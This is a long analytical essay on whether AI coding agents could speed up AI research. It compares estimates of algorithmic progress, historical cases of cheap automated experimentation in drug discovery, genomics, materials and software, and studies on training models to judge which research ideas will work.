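*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, compares two language models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth as much compute to train and scored higher. At that pace, the training compute needed to reach a given score would fall about 40-fold in a year. But the newer model writes much longer answers, which makes it more expensive to use and offsets part of the saving in training.

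The measure of algorithmic progress includes anything that saves training compute, such as better training text or distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one.

### Why the estimates differ

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how quickly algorithms have improved. Using models from 2012 to 2023, it found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, so it fell roughly threefold each year. Growth in compute still contributed more to better performance than algorithms did.

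Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and found a sixfold yearly saving. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold. The lowest figure comes from an experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), for which Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained small models using public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025.

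| Source | What it covers | Yearly saving in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 times | Halving time of 5 to 14 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 6 times | 1 to 50 times |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 times |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 times |
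| Dwarkesh Podcast | Pretraining of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6 times | 1.5 to 1.65 times |

Some of the difference comes from what the researchers count. Estimates limited to pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, leave out gains from later training. MIRI measures how fast developers catch up with a level of capability that someone has already reached. Developers who are catching up know that the level can be reached, and they can often train their own models on the outputs of the leader's model. The catch-up rate therefore probably overstates how fast a leading company could improve.

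The estimates are also uncertain. The sixfold figure depends on how much capability rises with compute, which Ho and colleagues estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models. The yearly saving is fourfold based on one family and twentyfold based on another. The 2024 estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's objection that this assumption could make the estimated rate up to nine times too high.

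*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources that put the halving time between six and eight months, but they don't all measure the same thing. Two measure the cost of training, and the third measures the cost of running a model, which has fallen mostly because of distillation.

It is still plausible that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls several-fold each year, but the rate alone doesn't show whether an automated coder could sustain it. Epoch AI points out that at tenfold a year, methods would have become about a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models have fairly similar designs. Much of the gain must therefore have come from something other than a long series of new algorithms.

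### Two changes that gained value with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the gains came from. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies that algorithmic progress cut the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team tried to reproduce that total one change at a time.

They began with ablation experiments, in which researchers swap a component of a model for an older version and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same accuracy. They tested the optimiser (the rule for adjusting a model during training), the way a model represents word order, and several other components. Most of the changes saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together implied that a small modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient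 as an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before the transformer, but the measured gain was 7.9 times.

Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and models that use only part of their network at a time raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

The rest seems to come from changes that save more compute as models get larger. A model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls with training compute *C* roughly as

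*L* = *E* + *a* · *C*^(−α)

where *E* is the error that no amount of training removes, *a* is a constant and α measures how fast the loss falls. Suppose two designs are equally good at 1 unit of compute, but α is 0.09 for the transformer and 0.06 for the LSTM. The transformer can then match an LSTM trained with 1,000 units by using 100, and one trained with a million by using 10,000. Its advantage grows from 10 to 100 times, although neither design has changed.

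Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. From these results, they extrapolated that the transformer's advantage would be about 77 times at 2017 training budgets and several hundred times at 2023 budgets.

The other large change was in how to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into the model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after their model. Following the 2020 recommendation wastes more compute as the budget grows.

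| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Changes whose value does not depend on scale | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares are logarithmic because the savings multiply. On these figures, someone who had found all the small improvements in 2012 would have gained little. Training budgets rose about fourfold a year, so even a tenfold saving would match less than two years of their growth, and the experiments found a smaller saving than that for the small changes. This is evidence against the idea that an AC could drive progress by making many small improvements.

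But the evidence is thin. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the LSTM curve extends to about 100,000 times the compute of any LSTM the researchers trained. The total is also smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Epoch AI adds that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than changes that need scale do.

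### What small experiments would have missed

Researchers limited to small experiments, whether people or AI systems, could probably have found the transformer. It performed much better than the LSTM even in Gundlach and colleagues' small tests, and anyone who compared several sizes would have seen its advantage increase with size.

Coding agents would have had more trouble finding the right balance of model size and data. Within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, their rule and the one that replaced it work about equally well. Later researchers traced the error in the first rule partly to the small size of the models. A thousand agents repeating those experiments could all have confirmed the wrong rule.

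Researchers who rely on small tests can discard methods that help only large models, as one of Forethought's interviewees warned, or keep methods that fail on large models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Besides the ability to code, agents would therefore need access to some large runs or a reliable way to predict large results from small ones.

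Even after agents find a better algorithm, a company may need more training compute to benefit from it. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. Suppose algorithms are at 10 on some scale and compute is at 40. Making the algorithms four times as good makes the AI system four times as capable, but the next fourfold improvement does nothing until the company gets more compute. In this extreme case, if an AC sped up research tenfold, the company's supply of chips would soon limit further gains in capability.

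Automated researchers have a better opportunity to improve data. In the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, changes in data between 2019 and 2025 made training 12 times as efficient, compared with only 3.7 times for changes in model design. Much of the work on data is filtering web text in different ways and checking which version trains a better model. Ryan Greenblatt noted that automated researchers could simply test such changes, so progress on data might speed up a lot.

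The 12-fold figure may exaggerate how much improving the data helps the leading models. The experiment used small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text, while larger ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. Most of the datasets were filtered from the same collection of web pages, and filtering can improve a fixed collection only so far. The comparison also underrates work on model design, much of which made very large training runs possible by helping to keep them stable and within memory limits. Measuring the compute saved at small scale misses that benefit.

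### The Bitter Lesson and the age of research

The best-known argument for crediting scale is Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. Chess researchers tried to program in an understanding of the game, but the system that defeated the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

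Sutton's examples count against one kind of cleverness, writing human expertise into a program, but they don't show that engineering is enough. Search and learning are also ideas, and somebody had to find forms of them that kept improving with more compute. Sutton also seems to think that present methods aren't sufficient. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

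Another argument for the engineering view is that AI researchers can improve systems without fully understanding them. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI researchers can optimise a system directly for the score they use to judge it, then measure it and try again. Medical researchers can't do this, for practical and ethical reasons. A fast, tireless programmer would be very useful in this process, as long as the score measures something worth having.

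Progress in other areas of computing also seems to have come from many small gains. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a study by Grace, who found that algorithms for chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving tended to improve in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over time.

But a smooth curve can also come from a single idea. Suppose a company adopts the transformer and then only trains larger models each year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its efficiency relative to an LSTM would appear to grow by about 63 percent a year, even though it would not grow at all relative to the previous year's transformer. Forecasters who attributed the 63 percent growth to research would expect too much from adding researchers.

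Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, thinks AI progress now mainly needs new ideas. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and the years from 2026 another age of research. A central theme of the interview, which Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*, is that people are better than models at applying what they have learned to new situations.

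If Sutskever is right, an AC could make present methods much cheaper and still lack something an SAR needs. He knows the work of a leading laboratory from the inside, but he has a stake in this view because he now runs Safe Superintelligence, which he describes as an "age of research" company. His emphasis also seems to have changed, since Patel titled one part of an earlier interview, from when Sutskever was still at OpenAI, "New ideas are overrated". His claim is also a forecast, so even if he is right that scaling is no longer enough, it may have been enough until 2025.

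### Reasoning models as a test case

Reasoning models are an example of an old idea becoming valuable later. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in September 2024. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers train them largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

Reinforcement learning was decades old by then, but earlier language models were too weak to benefit from it. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) explains that base models, which come out of pretraining, had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. In a thousand attempts, a model that solves one problem in a million will probably have no successes to learn from, while a model that solves one in twenty will have about fifty.

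Much engineering followed once the method worked. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its models' gains came from post-training and putting more compute into reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the pace of progress on four measures. On three of them, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted later results best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. Those three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. WeirdML also had few early results,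 so the test could have missed a change.

Reasoning training may not explain all of the progress, because developers also began to use more compute to answer each question at about the same time. Ho and colleagues (2025) found that the pace of progress nearly doubled from April 2024, several months before o1 came out. But their method is not precise enough to settle the matter, since it detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none.

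This history partly supports both sides. An AC given the idea in 2023 could have built the exercises, run the training and fixed the failures, which was most of the work. But somebody first had to judge that base models had become good enough and that the method deserved a large share of the company's compute. An AC might partly make up for weak judgment by retrying old methods whenever a better base model appeared. Reasoning training starts from a finished model, so a first test doesn't require another pretraining run.

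### Unusual insight or many people trying

A major new idea can be rare without requiring an exceptional researcher. Suppose 2,000 researchers each have a one in 1,000 chance of finding a major new design in a given year. In about 86 percent of years, at least one of them will succeed, and afterwards the success will look like that person's special insight. The record could look the same if only five people were capable of the discovery, because researchers seldom publish failed attempts.

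If several teams often found the same idea independently, that would suggest that the number of researchers matters more than individual insight. Insight would seem more important if an idea stayed undiscovered for years after everything it needed was available. Reasoning models don't fit that second pattern, since the delay came at least partly from weak base models. The correction of Kaplan's rule seems to owe more to careful measurement than to unusual insight, because Hoffmann and colleagues counted all of a model's parameters and the earlier work did not.

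The transformer is a harder case, because much of its measured advantage may come from later work on how to train it. Gundlach and colleagues note that the field took years to find the best way to scale transformers, while few researchers studied how to scale LSTMs. They acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap between the two. Researchers had also long considered a simple optimiser much worse than the standard one for transformers, until better settings almost closed the gap. An AC could do that kind of tuning well, and it could test rejected designs more thoroughly than people had time to.

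Epoch AI argues that large gains that need no extra training compute are probably hard to find, since thousands of researchers with strong incentives have been looking and would otherwise have found them already. Their failure is weaker evidence that AI systems making millions of attempts would also fail, but only if those attempts differ from one another and a person or system can recognise the good ones.

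## Whether cheap automated execution has sped up discovery before

Several other fields have made large parts of their research hundreds or thousands of times cheaper. Discovery then sped up in some of these fields, but in others the number of experiments soared while the rate of discovery hardly changed, because something else limited the work.

### More molecules, fewer drugs per dollar

To find a drug, chemists make many molecules, test them on proteins, cells and animals, and try the most promising ones in patients. From the 1980s, combinatorial chemistry let them make families of related molecules at once, and high-throughput screening let robots do much of the testing. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) quotes estimates that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and that testing a collection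 of molecules against a protein has become about ten times cheaper since the mid-1990s.

New drugs still became more expensive to develop. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of US drug approvals per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold. In 2012 Jack Scannell and his colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards in reference to Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip.

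The fall in drugs per dollar stopped around 2010. Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* describes a modest improvement since then. Yearly approvals have roughly doubled from 20 or 30, although more of the new drugs are for rare diseases and so help fewer patients. More recently, Scannell said in Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that the number of drugs per dollar has been flat since 2010. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the average cost of bringing a late-stage drug from discovery to launch at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. Companies also did not get better at choosing drugs that would succeed. Endpoints News reports that only 6 to 7 percent of the drugs that entered human trials between 2010 and 2017 succeeded.

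Scannell and Bosley's explanation is that the cheap tests are poor guides to what works in people. They use "predictive validity" to mean a test's correlation with the results that matter. In their model of drug research, where good candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in predictive validity can outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates tested.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose candidates' true values and test scores both follow a bell curve, and the company develops the highest-scoring candidate. The table gives that candidate's average true value, in standard deviations above a typical candidate.

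| Correlation between test and true value | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

A company whose test has a correlation of 0.4 would need about 23,000 candidates to match one with 1,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.5. Extra tests would be worth more if a few candidates were enormously better than the rest and the test could identify them. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested such a distribution, a power law, for AI experiments.

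Eroom's law has other causes besides poor tests. Cheap generic copies of old drugs now fill over 90 percent of American prescriptions, and a new drug has to beat them. Diseases with good animal tests, such as bacterial infections, also had good drugs early, and companies then moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which the tests are bad. Drug research might have declined even further without cheap screening, so the hundredfold fall doesn't measure what screening achieved. But the fall does show that a huge gain in one step can fail to make up for growing difficulty in the others.

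### Cheap genomes and disease genes

The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which uses the records of NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute. The steepest part of this 190,000-fold fall began in 2008, when machines that read many pieces of DNA at once came into use.

Geneticists used the new machines to look for genes that cause inherited diseases. They made about 170 discoveries a year from 2005 to 2009 and about 240 a year from 2010 to 2014, according to *Strategies to Uplift Novel Mendelian Gene Discovery for Improved Clinical Outcomes*. The rate then settled at around 250. *International Cooperation to Enable the Diagnosis of All Rare Genetic Diseases* gives a similar average of 259 a year for 2012 to 2015. Of these, 102 a year linked a new disease to a gene already linked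 to another disease.

Cheap sequencing therefore came with a gain of about 40 percent, much smaller than the fall in cost. Geneticists still had much to find, since one review predicted that more than 6,000 inherited conditions remained undiscovered. But they also still had to find enough patients with the same rare disease, often in several countries, and run experiments to show that a suspect gene caused it.

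Interpretation also became a bottleneck. Sequencing a patient turns up many rare variants, and many are harmless even when they lie in known disease genes. *Reassessment of Mendelian gene pathogenicity using 7,855 cardiomyopathy cases* describes larger tests that produced few extra diagnoses but ever more variants of unknown meaning. Even in 2023, large studies that sequenced protein-coding DNA typically diagnosed fewer than half of the patients, according to *Diagnostic implications of pitfalls in causal variant identification*.

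The count of disease genes leaves out other uses of cheap sequencing, such as tracking how a virus changes during an epidemic. It also doesn't show how many genes geneticists would have found without the new machines. They now use the machines for 87 percent of new disease-gene discoveries, and the older methods might have been running out of easy cases.

### Protein structures and chip design

Computers sped up work on protein structure. Measuring one protein's structure could take a laboratory months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted many structures about as accurately as experiments could measure them. By 2022 its developers had published more than 200 million predicted structures, while laboratories had measured roughly 200,000 in half a century.

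AlphaFold's developers had unusually good conditions. They could train it on that archive of measured structures, and a regular contest tested predictions against structures that nobody had published yet. The contest let them show that their cheap method had high predictive validity.

Biologists who wanted protein structures got them much faster, but drug companies gained less, because they can't tell from a protein's shape what will happen to a patient when a drug blocks the protein. Scannell considers the progress on protein structure real but argues that AI has advanced most in areas that rarely limit the pace of drug research.

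Engineers once drew circuits by hand, but nobody could design a modern chip with billions of transistors that way. Design software made such chips possible, but it did not make the number of transistors double any faster. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up this pace of doubling, known as Moore's law, took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine, and estimated that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate.

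These figures suggest how quickly growing difficulty could offset the gains from an AC. An 18-fold rise over about four decades means the effort doubled roughly every ten years. If a new tool tripled every chip researcher's output, it would make up for about 16 years of that rise. A company that used the tool to go faster would reach the harder problems sooner. The AI Futures Model includes the same effect in its β.

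Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing spending by the wages of skilled workers, so money spent on equipment counts as extra researchers. Some of the 18-fold rise in measured effort may therefore reflect more expensive tools. Companies may also have spent more because chips became more profitable, and the extra projects may have been less productive on average.

### A robot laboratory and its disputed materials

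Robots also run physical experiments. At the A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, software chooses the recipes, and the lab mixes powders, heats them and uses X-rays to identify the result. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski and colleagues reported that it made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days of continuous work.

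Leeman and colleagues (2024) checked the products one by one in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The software often misread the X-ray patterns. The predictions also gave each element its own fixed places in the crystal, although two elements often share them. Many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known compounds whose elements share places in this way.

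The A-Lab's developers accepted that people could analyse the patterns better, but said their aim had been to show what a laboratory could do on its own. The robots did run experiments day and night without help. But an error in interpretation can invalidate all 41 claimed discoveries, and a faster laboratory produces more results that someone has to check.

### More code than finished software

AI coding tools provide a more recent case. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

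| What they counted | Output with AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink at each stage because people still have to review the changes, combine them and decide when a version is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between one stage's output and the human effort at the next. This is not the elasticity between labour and compute, but the same formula applies. If the earlier stage's output and human effort had equal weights, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by at most 26 percent.

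They also looked at four large app marketplaces. Developers had published more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them.

The comparison is not a controlled experiment. Developers may adopt a tool just when they start a busy project, although Demirer and colleagues found no such pattern before adoption and no similar effect from coding tools without AI. Their data also exclude most software that companies write for their own use, which is the kind AI researchers depend on.

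The fall from 2.8 to 1.3 mostly describes the years before an AC. It matters less for the interval between an AC and an SAR, because an AC would also review and combine the changes, which would remove much of this bottleneck. The unused apps are closer to the problem in that interval, since an AC could finish any number of programs without knowing which ones were worth writing.

### Security, mathematics and algorithms

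In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for an effect of AI on discoveries themselves by checking whether the pace of discovery in three fields had changed around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data from public records, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain.

The change is sharpest in computer security, where researchers search software for flaws that an attacker could use.

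| Software | Flaws published in 2025 | Flaws published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) |

The new flaws may matter less on average. For cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI had low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. In the first half of 2026, published flaws rose by 45 percent, while flaws that attackers were known to have used rose by 10 percent, though attacks often come months after publication. AI's share of the increase is also uncertain. Only 1.3 percent of Microsoft's flaws in 2026 are credited even partly to AI, and companies have been spending more on looking for flaws.

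In mathematics, researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers in July 2026, about twice as many as in January, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. Progress on lists of open problems is a better measure. From 2019 to 2025, mathematicians solved just under two problems a year from Ben Green's list of 100. Since December 2025, two more and half of a third have been solved, and AI was responsible for one of the full solutions and the half. A mathematician working with Claude also disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. METR considers this weak evidence of acceleration, because such lists are short and solutions are rare.

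Records for faster or better algorithms showed no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year in playing strength. AI systems had made five contributions by August to a contest to train a small language model quickly, but these accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. An AI system also cut the 2.59-second record for training an image classifier by about 23 percent, which was not unusual compared with past improvements in that contest.

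This result puzzled Cunningham and Rush, because in January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported beating the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and spending very little on compute. Optimising algorithms is also the closest of the three fields to AI research. But only two of Cunningham and Rush's seven series include records with known AI help, so the other five may just show that few people tried using AI. AI companies may also be keeping their best methods secret. Anthropic limits how much Claude Fable 5 helps outsiders develop leading language models, which could slow progress in the public contests.

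The difference may also come partly from how people count discoveries. If every attempt has the same chance of finding a flaw, ten times as many attempts find ten times as many flaws. But an attempt sets a record only if it beats all earlier ones. Among independent and equally promising attempts, the first 100 would set about five records on average, and the next 900 would add only two or three. Improvements to a training program can build on each other, so new records should not become rare that quickly, but AI research as a whole is still more like setting records than finding flaws.

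### How AI research differs from drug research

A clinical trial can take years, while a small training run gives a result in hours or days. AI agents can therefore run many tests in the time one trial takes, using each result to plan the next. Training runs also don't involve patients who could be harmed if a run fails.

The drug companies had misleading quick tests as well as slow trials, and some quick tests in AI research are misleading too. An engineer who wants a program to run faster can measure its speed directly, but a researcher who wants a better training method for large models has to try it on small ones, which stand in for large models much as mice stand in for patients. Scannell warned that training AI on bad models of biology only gets researchers to wrong answers faster, and his warning would apply to such tests as well.

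AI companies are better placed than drug companies to find out which tests to trust. Drug companies never directly measure most of the correlations in Scannell and Bosley's model, because candidates that fail an early test don't go on to patients. An AI company could try 50 training methods on small models and then all 50 on larger ones, including those that had looked bad, and see how well the rankings agree. An AC could write and run the whole study, but the study would still need computing power. If each larger run needs 100 times as much as a small one, the 50 larger runs would use as much as 5,000 small ones.

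Cheap execution can also improve predictive validity by making it easier to combine different tests. Scannell co-founded a company to develop drugs for diseases of the nervous system partly because the compounds had already worked in mice, rats, pigs and macaques with very different injuries. Each of those tests was unreliable, but for different reasons, so their errors were unlikely to agree. In the bell-curve example, averaging four tests that each have a correlation of 0.4 and unrelated errors gives a correlation of about 0.66. That helps far more than running four times as many candidates through one test. Coding agents could easily build such varied tests, though the gain would be smaller if all the tests used small models, because their errors would tend to agree.

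The older cases may also understate the long-run effect of automated execution. Scannell compares AI in drug research to electricity in American factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts, so they gained little. Productivity rose greatly only after they rebuilt the factories, over the next 20 or 30 years, to supply power at each workstation. Demirer and colleagues' data end in 2026, when developers had used agents for only a short time, so the weak effect on releases may be like the small gains from the first electric motors. Software teams can reorganise much faster than factories, and an AC could do some of the rebuilding itself. Teams would still need to know which results to trust before they could stop having people check them.

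## Whether training on checkable coding tasks teaches research judgment

AI models learned to program well largely by practising on exercises that a computer can mark. If this practice also improves their research judgment, an AC could already have much of the judgment that an SAR needs. Otherwise, companies will have to train that judgment separately.

### How a model learns from an automatic test

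In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model gets a task, such as repairing a program, and makes several attempts. An automatic test scores each attempt 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, use a common version that compares each attempt with the others in its group:

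*A* = (*r* − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Here *r* is the attempt's score, and *A* sets how strongly training encourages that attempt, or discourages it if *A* is negative. If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A* is about +1.7 for each success and about −0.6 for each failure. If all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the task.

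The test doesn't show which decision made an attempt succeed, so training reinforces every decision in a successful attempt, good or bad. Over many tasks, it reinforces the good ones more because they appear more often in successful attempts. Suppose a model has to speed up a slow program. Attempts that first measure where the time goes succeed 60 percent of the time, and attempts that start rewriting at once succeed 20 percent. Training will teach the model to measure first, which is a good habit in research too.

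But every exercise comes with a goal and a test, so a model that correctly concluded that nobody needed the faster program would score zero. Coding practice can therefore improve tactical taste as a by-product, but it doesn't reward strategic taste. Tong and colleagues also note that the method is hard to apply to open-ended work such as generating ideas, which has no correct answer to check against.

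Anthropic considers it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could give a model the judgment to choose problems. It also says that more compute and data might not produce whatever separates a great researcher from a competent one.

### An agent with one number to improve

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let an agent work on a program that trains a small language model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that made training faster. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, its training sped up by 11 percent.

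Karpathy had already spent months tuning the program by hand. According to *Karpathy Agent Portends AI Final Boss Battle*, the agent found that he had chosen poor optimiser settings and had left regularisation, which discourages overfitting, out of one part of the model.

Andrej Karpathy's agent edits the program, trains the model for five minutes and checks how well the model predicts text. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* (Garry's List) reports about 12 experiments an hour and describes a run in which the agent kept 15 of 83 changes. Karpathy thinks a swarm of such agents could improve any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. He also thinks researchers at the big AI companies trust their intuition too much, according to *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* (The Decoder).

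He doesn't expect the gains to carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure. "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse," he said. *The End of Coding*, a guide to an interview with him, gives his explanation that developers use reinforcement learning to optimise models for code and mathematics, while the models still struggle with humour, nuance and knowing when to ask a question.

Karpathy's agent is consistent with his remark, because an agent that can test a guess in five minutes needs little judgment. Only about 3 percent of its 700 experiments led to an improvement. Critics told him he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that often vary a model's design at random. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker, because his agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet. A fair test of the agent's tactical taste would be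 to compare it with random search over the same number of experiments. If Karpathy is right, the agent should find more improvements.

The five-minute limit also affects which changes look good. One change the agent kept halved the amount of text the model reads before each adjustment, which allowed more adjustments in five minutes. That may not help in a run lasting weeks. Karpathy's 20 changes did carry over to a larger model, but that model was still fairly small.

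His remark about softer skills is one experienced user's impression of what developers had trained models to do by early 2026. It doesn't show that softer skills can't be trained, and researchers have found ways to turn some research decisions into checkable tasks.

### Predicting which idea will work

Suppose two researchers propose different ways to make a model reason better, and the company can try only one. A model can practise making this kind of choice on many past pairs of proposals, because once both have been tested, there is a right answer.

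For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers. Each pair had been compared on at least three benchmarks, and the method that did better on most of them counted as the winner. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict the winner and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method was newer than anything in the model's original training data.

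| Who made the prediction | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the search tool but no special training | 1,585 | About 52% |
| GPT-4.1 after training | 1,585 | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 after training | 45 harder pairs | 64.4% |
| Majority vote of five experts | The same 45 | 48.9% |
| The best expert on each topic | The same 45 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 after training | 33 from unpublished projects | 63.6% |

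A model that picks the better of two ideas 77 percent of the time tests about 1.5 times as many of the better ideas as one that guesses, with the same number of experiments. This kind of gain per experiment counts as taste in the forecasting models.

The comparison with experts is weaker than it looks. On 45 pairs, the model got 29 right, the experts' majority vote 22 and the best experts 27. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, much less than a team would spend before committing months of work. But Wen and colleagues picked the best experts by their scores on these same pairs, which inflates their 60 percent score. The safest conclusion is that people also find this task very hard.

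The results give only limited support to the idea that practice on checkable tasks transfers to judgment. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which had much more practice at reasoning than GPT-4.1, did about as well as GPT-4.1 or slightly better before special training. Wen and colleagues call this performance no better than guessing. That is slightly harsh, because they showed the model each pair of ideas in both orders and counted an answer only if the model gave it both times. Tossing a coin each time would give the right answer both times on only a quarter of the pairs.

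General ability did seem to help a model learn the task. The same training raised the score of GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, only from 45 to 53.7 percent, though part of the difference could be that GPT-3.5 knew less about recent research. Coding practice may therefore help a model learn research judgment faster without teaching it much directly.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result with a much smaller model. They took 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks. After training, their model chose the more successful idea 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5 without special training. GPT-5 improved by a few points when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence that better general reasoning helps.

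The skill was narrower than one would expect from the main score. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, the best version of the small model scored 49 percent and GPT-5 scored 46 percent. Both beat the 25 percent expected from random answers under the same two-order rule, but neither would be a reliable guide to which experiment to run.

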